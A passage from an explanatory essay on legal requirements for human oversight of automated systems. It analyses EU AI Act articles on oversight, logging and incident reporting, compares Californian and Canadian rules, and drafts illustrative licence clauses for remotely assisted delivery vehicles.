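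Regulators can reduce the delay by reviewing only significant changes. Under US aviation rules, a manufacturer that modifies an existing aircraft doesn't have to meet later standards if the change isn't significant, or if compliance would cost too much for the safety it adds. This saves effort, but it also lets old flight decks stay in production for decades, and small changes can add up to a large one. Under a 2022 US law, FDA can approve a plan for specified future changes together with a medical device, and the manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application. For a learned model, the plan might allow retraining on new data within set limits on accuracy, provided that the manufacturer also retests how well operators catch the model's errors.

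## How far current AI law covers the four principles

Trains, airliners and medical devices have their own safety regulators, but software that ranks job applicants usually doesn't, even though it too may rely on a person to catch its errors. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, which entered into force in August 2024, covers AI systems in many fields, and most of its requirements apply to systems it classes as high-risk.

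Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring and education. Annex I lists EU product laws. AI in a product covered by one of these laws is high-risk if the product's safety depends on the AI and the product needs a third-party check.

Suppose an employer buys software that scores job applications, and a recruiter reviews the applicants the software rejects. The software company is the provider, which develops the system or markets it as its own. The employer is the deployer, which uses the system under its own authority.

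### Why the delivery vehicles are mostly outside the Act

Section B of Annex I to the EU AI Act covers cars, aircraft and trains. Only a few of the Act's articles apply directly to high-risk AI in those products, and none of those articles requires human oversight, robustness or logging. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, the laws for those sectors are to include matching requirements "in due course".

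The amendment moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. The Commission must add the Act's design requirements to the machinery law by 2 August 2028. The amendment's list of articles whose content must carry over omits Article 26, which requires deployers to give overseers training and authority. Employers would therefore not have this duty, though they have others under workplace-safety law.

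Medical devices and lifts remain in Section A, where the AI Act applies alongside the product law. The Commission can still limit particular AI Act requirements if the product law already protects people at least as well. It has until August 2027 to specify which ones.

The Act's own oversight rules will therefore apply mainly to Annex III systems, whose typical harm is an unfair decision rather than a collision. The delivery company could still become a deployer of such a system if it used AI to evaluate its operators' performance, because Annex III covers systems that monitor workers.

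### Information load: Article 14

The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers to design a high-risk system, including its human-machine interface, so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. Overseers must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand the system's relevant capacities and limits, watch for anomalies, interpret the output correctly and remain aware of automation bias.

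The article doesn't say how much work an overseer can handle. If the hiring software rejects 240 applicants a day and the recruiter has six hours to review them, she has 90 seconds for each. A court might decide that nobody can oversee the software effectively at that speed, but the Act gives no figure for it to apply. The article doesn't mention overseers with too little to do, either.

Being aware of automation bias also gives people little protection against it. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) cites an experiment by Wang and others in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. This doesn't show that the AI made the clinicians less accurate overall, since it may have prevented other errors. But they still accepted wrong answers despite their medical training, and a warning on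 the recruiter's screen is unlikely to work much better than that training did.

Article 14 is more specific about remote biometric identification, for example software that matches faces in a crowd against a database. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. If each reviewer misses 20% of false matches and their errors are independent, both miss only 4% (0.2 × 0.2). If half of each reviewer's misses have a cause that also misleads the other, such as a close resemblance, the beta-factor model gives:

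0.5 × 0.2 + (0.5 × 0.2)² = 11%

The second reviewer still helps, but less than simple multiplication suggests. National or EU law can waive the requirement for a second reviewer in policing, border control, migration and asylum if lawmakers consider it disproportionate, so it may not apply where a false match could lead to an arrest.

### Safe failure: Article 15 and the stop function

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise from their interaction with people. Providers may achieve this through redundancy, which "may include backup or fail-safe plans" (text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). A backup is one option among several, and the article doesn't say when a system needs one. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and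 Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in the article's robustness provisions, which it says earlier research had largely neglected.

Article 14 comes closer to the safe-failure principle. The overseer must be able to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". This requirement is useful even for the hiring software. If the recruiter notices that the software is rejecting everyone from one university, hundreds of rejection emails may already be waiting to go out, so a safe stop would hold those emails as well as stop the scoring.

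The stop function in the AI Act works only if somebody uses it. Unlike UN Regulation 157, the Act doesn't require a system to stop by itself when the overseer fails to respond. It also doesn't specify what to do if the system has no safe way to halt.

The deployer has a slower way to stop the system. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk, it must suspend use and tell the provider or distributor and the authority (European Commission, *Article 26*). The article doesn't require a plan for doing the work in the meantime, so an employer that no longer has enough recruiters to read applications by hand will be reluctant to suspend its software.

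### Transfer of control: "intervene" and "override"

Under Article 14, overseers must also be able to decide not to use the system, or to "disregard, override or reverse" its output. The Act doesn't define these words. In ordinary English, the recruiter disregards a score by ignoring it, overrides a rejection by inviting the applicant anyway, and reverses it by withdrawing a rejection the software has already sent.

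These abilities differ greatly, but the text joins them with "or". A provider could argue that it complies if the recruiter can ignore the score and press the stop button, even though this would make her a trivial monitor by Chiodo and colleagues' test. They criticise Article 14 for not distinguishing between such arrangements. This argument might fail, because the person must still be able to oversee the system "effectively", but the text doesn't rule it out.

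The Commission appears to take a stricter view when interpreting which systems count as high-risk. Some systems used for an Annex III purpose can be exempt from the high-risk class, for example if they only prepare material for a human assessment. Bauer reports that under the Commission's draft classification guidelines, a provider can't gain an exemption by adding a reviewer who can't in fact overturn the output. The guidelines interpret the classification rules rather than Article 14, but it would be odd if such a reviewer satisfied Article 14.

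Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't specify how much time a person must have to take control. It also doesn't require a takeover request, a check that the person is ready, or a display showing who has control. The overseer has to detect anomalies, a task Bainbridge thought people did badly.

The recruiter can manage without a time budget because a rejection can usually wait an hour. The lack of a time budget is more serious for other Annex III systems, which include safety components in the supply of water, gas and electricity. If software controlling a water treatment plant gave its operator ten seconds to correct a chlorine dose, the Act would not specify whether that was enough time.

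### Logging: Articles 12, 19 and 26

High-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The European Commission's *Article 12* page lists three purposes for the logs: helping to identify risks and substantial modifications, supporting the provider's monitoring after sale, and letting the deployer monitor the system in use. Reconstructing an incident is not a listed purpose, although logs kept to identify risks would often help with it.

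For remote biometric identification, the article requires logs to record at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified it. It does not list required contents for other systems. The hiring software's log might show every score and rejection but not whether the recruiter opened an application before approving its rejection.

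The provider and the deployer must each keep the automatic logs under their control for an appropriate period of at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Article 19 sets out the provider's duty in detail, and Article 26 sets out the deployer's. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* also lists the provider's duty. If these articles applied to the delivery company, its 180-day limit would be slightly too short, because six months is at least 181 days.

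Six months is a minimum, and the appropriate period may be much longer, because lawsuits such as the Benavides case can begin long after an incident. Other laws may also give companies reasons to keep more. Bauer points to the revised Product Liability Directive, which EU countries must write into national law by 9 December 2026. It lets courts order disclosure of evidence and presume a defect or causation in some cases, including where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

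### Serious incidents: Article 73

Logs help regulators only if they learn that something has gone wrong. Providers must report a serious incident as soon as they establish a link with the AI system or a reasonable likelihood of one. The latest dates are on the European Commission's *Article 73* page:

| Type of incident | Latest report after awareness |
|---|---|
| Widespread infringement, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
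| Death | 10 days |
| Other serious incident | 15 days |

The first report may be incomplete, so a provider can meet the deadline before it has found the cause. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

The article also protects evidence. The provider must inform the authorities before changing the system as part of its investigation in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. If the hiring software had rejected applicants because of their ethnicity, the provider would have to inform the authorities before retraining the model.

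The duty to report serious incidents does not cover near misses, because an incident counts as serious only if it leads to harm such as death, serious property damage or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. Nobody has to report a case in which an overseer stops a dangerous action at the last moment, even though such cases are some of the best evidence of how a design fails.

The Commission has published draft guidance on reporting serious AI incidents. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* says that a provider who doesn't know exactly where an incident occurred should use the deployer's business location, which matters for software that runs online. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* notes that authorities can order measures such as a recall within seven days of receiving a report, which gives providers some reason to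 prefer that an incident not count as serious.

### Who is responsible for the person and the machine together

The Act divides the duties between the provider and the deployer according to what each controls. The provider builds oversight measures into the system, or identifies measures for the deployer to carry out. Before selling the system, the provider also assesses whether it complies with the Act. The deployer follows the instructions, monitors the system and assigns overseers who have the necessary "competence, training and authority", as well as support.

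*EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns against treating an organisational chart as proof of human oversight, as many companies do. It recommends that employers also record who the reviewer is, what they may decide, what should make them intervene, who they can call on for help, and what happens when the system behaves abnormally.

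Even with such records, dividing duties between the provider and the employer leaves a gap. The provider's instructions might tell employers to have a trained recruiter review every rejection, and an employer might train one, give her authority to reverse rejections and send her 240 a day. The provider must test its software, but the Act doesn't explicitly require the tests to include recruiters working at that speed. The employer must monitor the software but doesn't have to measure whether the recruiter improves the software's decisions. Both might comply even if she catches almost none of the mistaken rejections, unless a court decides that the "necessary support" includes enough time.

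The 2026 amendment may reduce a different gap, which arises when a provider builds its product on another company's model. The two companies must agree in writing what information, technical access and help the provider needs to comply. The amended text lists AI models among the things these agreements cover. The provider could use the agreement to demand notice before the model changes, although the text doesn't specifically require this.

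### The criticism of the 2021 draft

Crootof and colleagues used the Commission's 2021 draft of the Act as an example of how not to regulate hybrid systems. They liked its requirements for risk assessment, logging and monitoring, but thought its treatment of the overseer was poor.

Their first objection was that the draft made nobody responsible for the person and the machine as a whole. It required providers to build the system in a certain way, and mainly required deployers, which it called users, to follow the instructions. It didn't require deployers to train the overseer, give her authority, protect her from overstimulation or arrange her shifts to limit fatigue. The final text directly addresses training and authority. It doesn't mention shifts or fatigue, and it still doesn't make anyone responsible for how well the person and machine perform together.

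Crootof and colleagues also feared that the draft would overload the overseer. It gave her more abilities and powers instead of designing around known human limits, and so might set her up for blame when the system failed. The final text softens this slightly by requiring her to "properly understand" the system's relevant capacities and limitations, where the draft said "fully understand". But she still has to watch for anomalies, interpret the output and resist automation bias, and the Act doesn't require the provider to show that one person can do all of this at once.

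The third criticism was that providers would assess themselves, unlike companies that need a regulator's licence. This remains largely true. According to the 2026 amendment, biometric systems are currently the only Annex III systems for which outside assessors have a role, so the hiring software's provider will check its own work. Authorities can investigate afterwards, but by then the software may have rejected thousands of people.

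Crootof and colleagues doubted that anyone could verify whether an overseer protects fundamental rights, and the final Act doesn't solve this problem. Reasonable reviewers may disagree about whether a hiring decision was fair, whereas a railway regulator can count deaths. Bauer adds that even an overseer's ability to override is hard to verify, because regulators can see that a company assigned and trained her but can't easily see whether she would notice an error. He runs a compliance firm that may profit from such doubts, but the planted-error tests in the delivery centre exist because of the same difficulty.

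### Dates, guidelines and standards

Nobody yet has to comply with the Act's high-risk requirements. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives these dates:

- **2 December 2027** for systems that are high-risk under Annex III
- **2 August 2028** for systems that are high-risk under Annex I

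Lawmakers postponed the duties because the standards were late and many national authorities weren't ready. The amendment also clarifies an exemption for older systems. If a provider lawfully sells one copy of its hiring software before December 2027, it can go on selling copies of the same type without meeting the high-risk requirements until the provider significantly changes the design. This avoids forcing companies to rebuild working products, but it also gives them a reason to put off significant improvements, including safer screens.

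Standards are meant to turn the Act's general wording into engineering requirements. A provider that follows a harmonised standard can be presumed to comply once the Commission publishes the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* describes the first standard written for the Act, which appeared in 2026 and covers quality management. Standards for other areas, including logging, are still to come.

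The draft European standard on logging, EN 18229-1, also covers human oversight. CEN plans to publish it in May 2027, about seven months before the Annex III duties begin. A provider that waits for it will have little time to redesign a screen, test it with users and fix the parts that users get wrong.

The Commission's guidelines are also incomplete. Its draft on high-risk classification was open for comment until 23 June 2026. Guidelines on combining the Act with the product laws in Annex I are due by 1 August 2027, and guidance on monitoring systems after sale by 2 September 2027. Until the duties apply, an employer that wants proof of effective oversight has to ask for it in the contract.

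### Laws that require human review, and laws that set conditions for it

Many laws require a person to take part in automated decisions but specify little about how. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly significant effects. Some of the exceptions come with a right to human intervention, but the article doesn't specify what information or how much time the person intervening should have.

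California's rules on automated decisions do set conditions for the reviewer. They form part of privacy regulations that took effect in January 2026, and businesses already using such technology have until January 2027 to comply with them. If a business uses software to replace human judgement in a significant decision, such as hiring or lending, it must tell people beforehand and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. A reviewer counts as human involvement only if she:

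- knows how to interpret and use the output
- analyses it together with other relevant information
- has authority to change the decision

A recruiter who approves rejections without reading the applications would fail this test, so the employer would still owe applicants the notice. But the rule also gives employers an incentive to overstate human involvement, because these requirements don't apply to decisions where that involvement is real. The rule sets no minimum review time per case and doesn't require a test of how many errors the reviewer catches.

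Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making is an administrative policy that binds most federal departments. It sorts systems into four levels by their likely impact. At the two highest levels, a person must make the final decision, staff must complete training on the system, and the department must have a contingency plan or backup in case the system becomes unavailable. At the highest level, staff must repeat the training, and the department must be able to verify that they have completed it.

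The Canadian backup requirement fills a gap in the EU Act, since a department with a working alternative can switch the software off and keep operating. But neither California nor Canada limits how many cases a reviewer handles or specifies how much time to allow for a transfer of control.

### Could an oversight requirement make things worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal scholar Ben Green divided these policies into those that restrict solely automated decisions, those that emphasise human discretion, and those that require meaningful human input. Chiodo and colleagues summarise him as arguing that these policies generally fail to fix the basic flaws in controversial algorithms, and that they also make the algorithms seem legitimate and protect vendors and agencies from accountability.

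In this argument, an agency wants to use software that many people distrust, and lawmakers allow it if an official reviews the results. The official can't reliably find the errors, but her presence reassures the public, so the agency keeps software that it might otherwise have had to abandon. When someone is harmed, the vendor can point out that its software only gave advice.

A US system for controlling opioid prescriptions shows part of this pattern. Many states require doctors or pharmacists to consult an algorithm that scores a patient's risk of misusing drugs. Researchers worry that the tool mistakes cancer patients for people who visit several doctors to collect drugs, and that it is biased against women. The company behind it insists that the score should not replace a doctor's diagnosis. Doctors have formal authority to overrule the score, but doing so could end their careers because,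 as Crootof and colleagues explain, they risk prosecution for overprescribing.

Chiodo and colleagues also cite Sele and Chugunova, who found that people were more willing to adopt an algorithm when a human was in the loop, although human involvement could make the decisions less accurate. This fits Green's worry, because the person makes the system more acceptable without making it better.

Green recommends moving from human to institutional oversight. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all, then show evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works. The public could examine both before the agency adopted the system.

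Crootof and colleagues accept much of the diagnosis but disagree that human oversight is generally the wrong tool. They argue that lawmakers can make it work in some settings by choosing a clear role for the human and designing the system around it, and that other rules will work better elsewhere. The Michigan audit gives both sides some support, because fraud accusations that a person had reviewed were wrong much less often than the others, but many of the reviewed accusations were still wrong.

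Another answer, which Chiodo and colleagues attribute to Salloch and Eriksen, is for doctors and patients to decide together whether to use a medical AI system and how to interpret its results. The people overseeing the system would then regularly question whether it should be used at all. This may suit a consultation with time for discussion, but it is hard to imagine when a recruiter has 90 seconds per applicant.

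The EU Act also doesn't rely on overseers alone. Providers must manage risks, check their data and meet accuracy requirements, and Article 14 treats oversight as particularly important for the risks that remain after these steps. The Act also bans some uses outright. Green's objection is therefore weaker against the Act than against a law whose only safeguard is human approval. It remains strong wherever a provider uses human oversight to excuse a defect it could have fixed, and the Act doesn't require evidence that would reveal this.

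The following table shows what the Act requires for the systems it fully covers, what it leaves to standards or guidelines, and what is missing.

| Subject | Required | Left to standards or guidelines | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information load | An interface that allows effective oversight; overseers who can understand the output and know about automation bias | How to design and check the interface | Limits on workload; protection against fatigue and underload |
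| Safe failure | Resilience to errors and faults; a way to stop in a safe state; suspension of use when there may be a risk | How much resilience is enough, and when a system needs a backup | An automatic response when nobody intervenes; a plan for working without the system |
| Transfer of control | The ability to disregard, override or reverse the output, and to intervene or stop the system | What makes these abilities effective | A takeover request, a time budget, a readiness check and a display of who has control |
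| Recording | Automatic logs, kept for at least six months; reports of serious incidents | Which events to log, and in how much detail | For most systems, an explicit duty to record what the overseer saw and did; reports of near misses |
| Person and machine together | Overseers with competence, training, authority and support | What evidence shows that oversight is effective | A test of their combined performance, and someone responsible for the result |

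## Writing a requirement that can be checked and enforced

A licence or a contract can fill some of the gaps in the AI Act by setting a time limit or demanding a test. But if the wording is loose, a company can comply without making anyone safer. Suppose a city lets the delivery company operate only under a licence, and an official drafts this condition:

> The company shall ensure that its vehicles receive timely human assistance.

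The company could comply by sending every waiting vehicle an automatic message within a second. It could also report its average wait for the whole day. If operators answer 204 requests after one minute on average, and 36 requests from a snowy hour after 13 minutes, the daily average is only 2.8 minutes.

### Repairing the condition step by step

1. **Name the harm and the operator's role.** The harm is a stationary vehicle that blocks traffic, perhaps including an ambulance, and the operator is there to get it moving. She can't prevent sudden collisions, so they need a separate condition that applies to the vehicle.
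2. **Choose what to measure.** Chiodo and colleagues describe the fire at Notre-Dame cathedral in April 2019. The alarm reached an employee on his third day in the job, who sent a guard to check, but the guard climbed to the attic of the wrong building. Nobody called the fire brigade until more than 30 minutes after the first alarm. A rule about how quickly someone reacted to the alarm might have recorded a success. The licence should therefore cover both the wait for an operator and the time the vehicle blocks the road.
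3. **Set the threshold and the conditions.** The limit should apply to the busiest hours. It also has to allow for chance. Three operators would answer about 95% of the 36 requests in a snowy hour within five minutes, so if the licence demanded 95% in every hour, a second late answer would break it. A limit of 90% over the month's ten busiest hours gives three operators a margin, while two would clearly fail.
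4. **Name the responsible party.** This should be the licence holder, even if another company employs the operators, perhaps in another country.
5. **State the evidence.** The company's word isn't enough. Senator Markey's office, which questioned seven US companies about their remote staff in 2026, reports that all of them claimed their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice from those staff. An NTSB investigation of an incident with a Waymo vehicle casts doubt on this.
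6. **Fix the consequence of failure and the date of review.** If the only penalty is to withdraw the licence, officials may hesitate to use it for a moderate failure. For the review, Crootof and colleagues point to a useful practice in US railway regulation, where companies document their assumptions about human performance so that they can later compare them with experience.

Many proposed checks stop short of the fifth step. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) matches the Act's requirements with ways to verify them, including a check on whether operators can supervise the system and intervene when necessary. An assessor would still need a test and a pass mark for that check. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) predicts that future checks will range from simple checklists to experiments on whether oversight works,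 and warns that checklists may not achieve the Act's aim of reducing risk.

### Four specimen clauses

No regulator has adopted the following illustrative clauses, and most of the numbers come from the hypothetical fleet. "The company" means the licence holder. The city reviews every number after two years.

**Clause 1: waiting time (illustrative).** *Over the ten busiest hours of each month, taken together, an operator shall start work on at least 90% of requests within five minutes of the vehicle sending them. Automatic messages do not count. The company shall report the number of requests in each hour, and every case in which a vehicle blocks a lane for more than 20 minutes. If it misses the 90% limit, it shall run no more than 25 vehicles until it has met the limit for a full month.*

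The figure of 25 comes from the same queue model. If each vehicle sends as many requests as on the snowy afternoon, two operators could answer just over 90% of the requests from 25 vehicles within five minutes. The company could deal with the harm by either shrinking the fleet or hiring a third operator.

Nobody can judge staffing without the hourly counts. Waymo's *Advice not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote assistance staff on duty for a fleet of 3,000, or roughly 43 vehicles each. At that ratio, about one operator would cover the whole delivery fleet. Whether that is enough depends on how often the vehicles send requests for help. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that none of the seven companies told Markey how often their remote staff intervene.

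**Clause 2: response to faults (illustrative).** *For each fault in the schedule, the vehicle shall respond as listed without any action by an operator. A tester whom the city approves shall simulate each fault 300 times in varied conditions. If the vehicle fails once, the company shall not use that software version on public roads. The company shall list every place on its routes where stopping is unsafe, with another tested response for each. It shall add any newly discovered fault to the schedule within 30 days.*

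| Fault | Required response |
|---|---|
| Radio link lost during remote driving at 50 km/h | Stop within 31 metres on a dry, level road |
| Camera blocked | Slow to 20 km/h within five seconds |
| Main brakes losing pressure | Stop with the backup brakes within 50 metres |
| Possible collision | Stay still until someone at the scene has looked under the vehicle |

Without the last sentence of the clause, the company would have no duty to deal with a fault that the drafters had missed.

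**Clause 3: takeovers (illustrative).** *When a moving vehicle asks an operator to take control, it shall give her at least 18 seconds. Once the company has recorded 300 takeovers in service, it shall set the time so that at least 297 of the latest 300 operators' responses would have been quick enough. A request that nobody answers counts as too slow. If the operator has not taken control by the deadline, the vehicle shall stop before it reaches the obstacle. If it detects the obstacle too late to give her the full time, it shall stop first and transfer control while stationary. If more than three of the latest 300 responses are too slow for any time the vehicle can offer, the company shall make all transfers while stationary.*

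The clause counts unanswered requests, which averages from takeover experiments often leave out. Even three slow takeovers in 300 are consistent with a true rate of about 2.6%, so the automatic stop still has to work.

**Clause 4: records (illustrative).** *From the log alone, an investigator whom the city appoints shall be able to establish what the vehicle sensed, what it decided and did, what the operator saw and heard, what she did, who controlled each function, and which versions were running. Each quarter the city shall choose eight past requests at random and stage two incidents on a test track. The company shall deliver all ten records within five working days. If the investigator cannot answer a question, or answers wrongly about a staged incident, the company shall correct the fault within 30 days and pass a new test.*

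The city can compare the staged incidents with its own video, and the random choice prevents the company from preparing only its best records.

### What gives a clause its force

The same sentence has different effects in a statute and in a contract.

| Instrument | Who can enforce it | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Regulators, prosecutors and courts | Binds every company it covers | Slow to change |
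| Technical standard | Nobody, unless a law, licence or contract refers to it | Engineers can describe tests in detail | The companies it affects often help write it |
| Licence condition | The licensing authority | Can restrict operation quickly | Works only where the activity needs a licence |
| Procurement contract | The buyer | Can demand more than the law does | Gives a pedestrian no protection of her own |
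| Insurance | The insurer, through prices and terms | Can reward good evidence with a lower premium | The insurer may exclude the risk or never check it |
| Liability | Injured people, through the courts | Can cover failures that nobody foresaw | Comes after the harm, and the company may be unable to pay |

California's rules for autonomous vehicles show how licence conditions can work. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* announced standards for remote staff, reports of immobilised vehicles, and a power to limit a company's fleet size, locations, speed or weather conditions. ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations; autonomous trucks get testing green light* reports that companies must also answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds. Any requirement that copies this limit should define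 what counts as an answer, because a recorded greeting could otherwise satisfy it.

California also requires test driving before it grants a permit. California Insider's *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* gives the minimum for light vehicles as 50,000 miles at each phase. Even if a company drove those miles without a serious failure, the true rate could still be one failure in about 16,700 miles. At that rate, a fleet that drives four million miles a week, as Waymo's does, would have about 240 serious failures a week. Test driving can reveal common problems, but the evidence for safety has to come mostly from other sources, and the state also requires a structured safety case.

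Where no licence exists, a buyer can set requirements in a contract. Crootof and colleagues suggest, for instance, that governments buy only facial recognition systems that reach a minimum accuracy and have been designed and tested for successful human intervention.

The contract also needs a payment for failure that is large enough to matter. Bauer uses a simple condition for full compensation:

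payment per proven failure ≥ loss per failure ÷ share of failures the buyer can prove

If a stuck vehicle costs a supermarket €200 in spoiled food, and the supermarket can prove only half of the failures, the payment for each proven failure has to be €400 to match the loss on average. Courts may not enforce a much larger payment. English courts refuse one that is out of all proportion to the buyer's legitimate interest, and Bauer knows of no court that has accepted maintaining human oversight as such an interest. If better logs let the supermarket prove 90% of the failures, €222 would be enough.

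Insurance and liability work better as supports than as the main means of enforcement. A company with €1 million in assets that causes €10 million of harm can't pay for most of it, so the threat of a lawsuit deters it less than it should. Compulsory insurance would pay for more of the harm, but it encourages safety only if the insurer checks the company's evidence. Insurers can also withdraw coverage, as some did with the generative-AI exclusions of January 2026 that Bauer describes. In February 2025, the European Commission dropped its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made some claims easier to prove.

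For the delivery vehicles, the best arrangement is probably a statute that states the general duties and the city's powers, a standard that describes the tests, and a licence that contains the numbers. The city can then change a requirement from five minutes to four without asking parliament.

### The moral crumple zone

A company can break every clause and still escape blame if the public and the courts look only at the operator. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame when an automated system she could barely control fails, which protects the reputation of the technology and its designers.

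Less than two weeks after the accident at Three Mile Island, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* blamed it primarily on human error. Elish finds a more systematic cause of such blame in how autopilots are certified. An autopilot meets its standard if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. If the handover then goes badly, as on Air France 447, the autopilot has still officially worked, so only the pilot is left to blame. A US regulation also makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, no matter how much of the flying computers do.

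Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, which investigators traced to its software. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, by which time the manufacturer had already been found at fault. Elish concludes that moral crumple zones tend to form just after a highly publicised accident, before anyone has established the causes. She studied public blame in a few famous cases, mainly in the United States, so she can't say how often operators are blamed unfairly or how courts treat them.

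Chiodo and colleagues note that the operator in the Tempe collision bore all the criminal liability, although Uber had failed to act on safety flaws. She had been looking at her phone, so she may have deserved some of it. But Uber had chosen to delay the alert and to put one person alone in the vehicle, and punishing her did nothing to correct either choice.

First, a requirement should assign each duty to whoever controls the matter. The designer controls how early an alert sounds, and the employer controls shifts, staffing and bonuses. None of the four sample clauses requires the operator to be attentive, because the company could then treat each lapse in attention as the operator's breach rather than its own.

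The second answer is to limit the operator's liability. A statute could protect her from prosecution and lawsuits unless she acted deliberately or with serious negligence, and unless the company proves that she had the time, information and authority to prevent the harm. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act already gives the user of a self-driving car similar protection until the time allowed for taking over runs out. The log would often provide the deciding evidence, as the screen's record did for vehicle 17's operator.

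Such protection might make some operators careless, though an employer could still discipline or dismiss them. The company must also be liable, or victims would have nobody to claim from. If several companies contributed to an accident, a court may be unable to tell whose mistake caused it. Chiodo and colleagues point to British asbestos cases, in which workers had inhaled fibres at several employers. In 2006 the House of Lords ruled that an employer responsible for 30% of the exposure, for example, should pay 30% of the damages. Parliament soon reversed this for mesothelioma, the cancer in these cases, and made each employer liable for the full amount. The second rule is better for victims when one of the companies has gone bankrupt.

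### Objections to making the principles law

**Companies can game a threshold.** Under clause 1, a request that has waited six minutes is already late, so a manager who cares only about the 90% would tell operators to answer a newer one first. The company could also program its vehicles to ask for help less often, even when they need it. The best response is to add measures that get worse when a company games the first one, such as the 20-minute reports, and to run unannounced tests. These steps make gaming harder and more expensive but don't end it, because a company will always know more than the city about what the city isn't measuring.

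**Small firms pay more per vehicle.** A trial costs about the same for 40 vehicles as for 4,000. The waiting limit also favours large fleets, because a big team copes better with clusters of requests. In the queue model, a company with 40 vehicles needs three operators on the snowy afternoon, or one for every 13 vehicles, while a company with 400 needs 20, or one for every 20 vehicles.

Small companies could share a control centre and use free templates to reduce their paperwork. Gaube and colleagues have published one for documenting and assessing how people oversee an AI system. The city could also accept less evidence from a company whose vehicles drive slowly and transfer control only while stationary. But it shouldn't accept a more dangerous vehicle because a small company owns it, so some companies will probably leave the market. The public would then face higher prices and less competition.

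Fixed numbers in a rule become outdated, and revising the rule can be slow. California first allowed driverless testing and deployment in April 2018. California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) calls the rules of 28 April 2026 the most significant update since then. The revision took a year from the start of public comment, and the provisions on emergency response did not take effect until July. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* records three rounds of comments.

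Lawmakers can put the numbers in licences, or use formulas so that a faster vehicle has to request help at a greater distance. A review date forces someone to look at the numbers again. But if the city can easily tighten a number, it can also easily loosen it, and companies will lobby for that. Publishing the evidence behind every change would help only if people read it.

**Regulators lack expertise.** Canellas, Miller and colleagues (2020), writing as cognitive engineers in *Framing Human-Automation Regulation*, argue that engineers and lawyers should work together on such rules. An inspector also needs less expertise to check a precise clause than a word like "effective", because the expertise goes into writing the clause. But somebody still has to run the trials, and *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* stresses that this takes substantial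 experience with user studies. Outside testers can provide that experience, as long as the city chooses them and the company only pays. If nobody at the city can spot a poor trial, this won't work, and it would be safer to use simple design rules or allow fewer vehicles.

**Rules for trains may not suit decisions about rights**, though some parts of the clauses transfer well. An employer can record how long a recruiter spends on each application, whether she can reverse a rejection, and whether she notices planted errors, such as a qualification the software missed. Courts can also examine what a reviewer actually does. Chiodo and colleagues cite a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, in which the EU's Court of Justice treated a credit score as a solely automated decision where a lender relied heavily on it.

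Planted errors work only where everyone agrees on the right answer, and people often disagree about what is fair. The law can give the applicant a right to reasons and an appeal. These rights are worth having, but they protect the fairness of the process and don't measure the result. No reply fully answers this part of the objection.

It is weaker still where people object to a system's purpose rather than its errors. Crootof and colleagues discuss police use of facial recognition. A well-trained reviewer with enough time might prevent many false arrests, and a clause could require a test of whether she does. But many critics object to how much power the technology gives the police, and the reviewer would make it more accurate without reducing that power. Lawmakers who share their concern would have to restrict what the police may use it for, or ban it.
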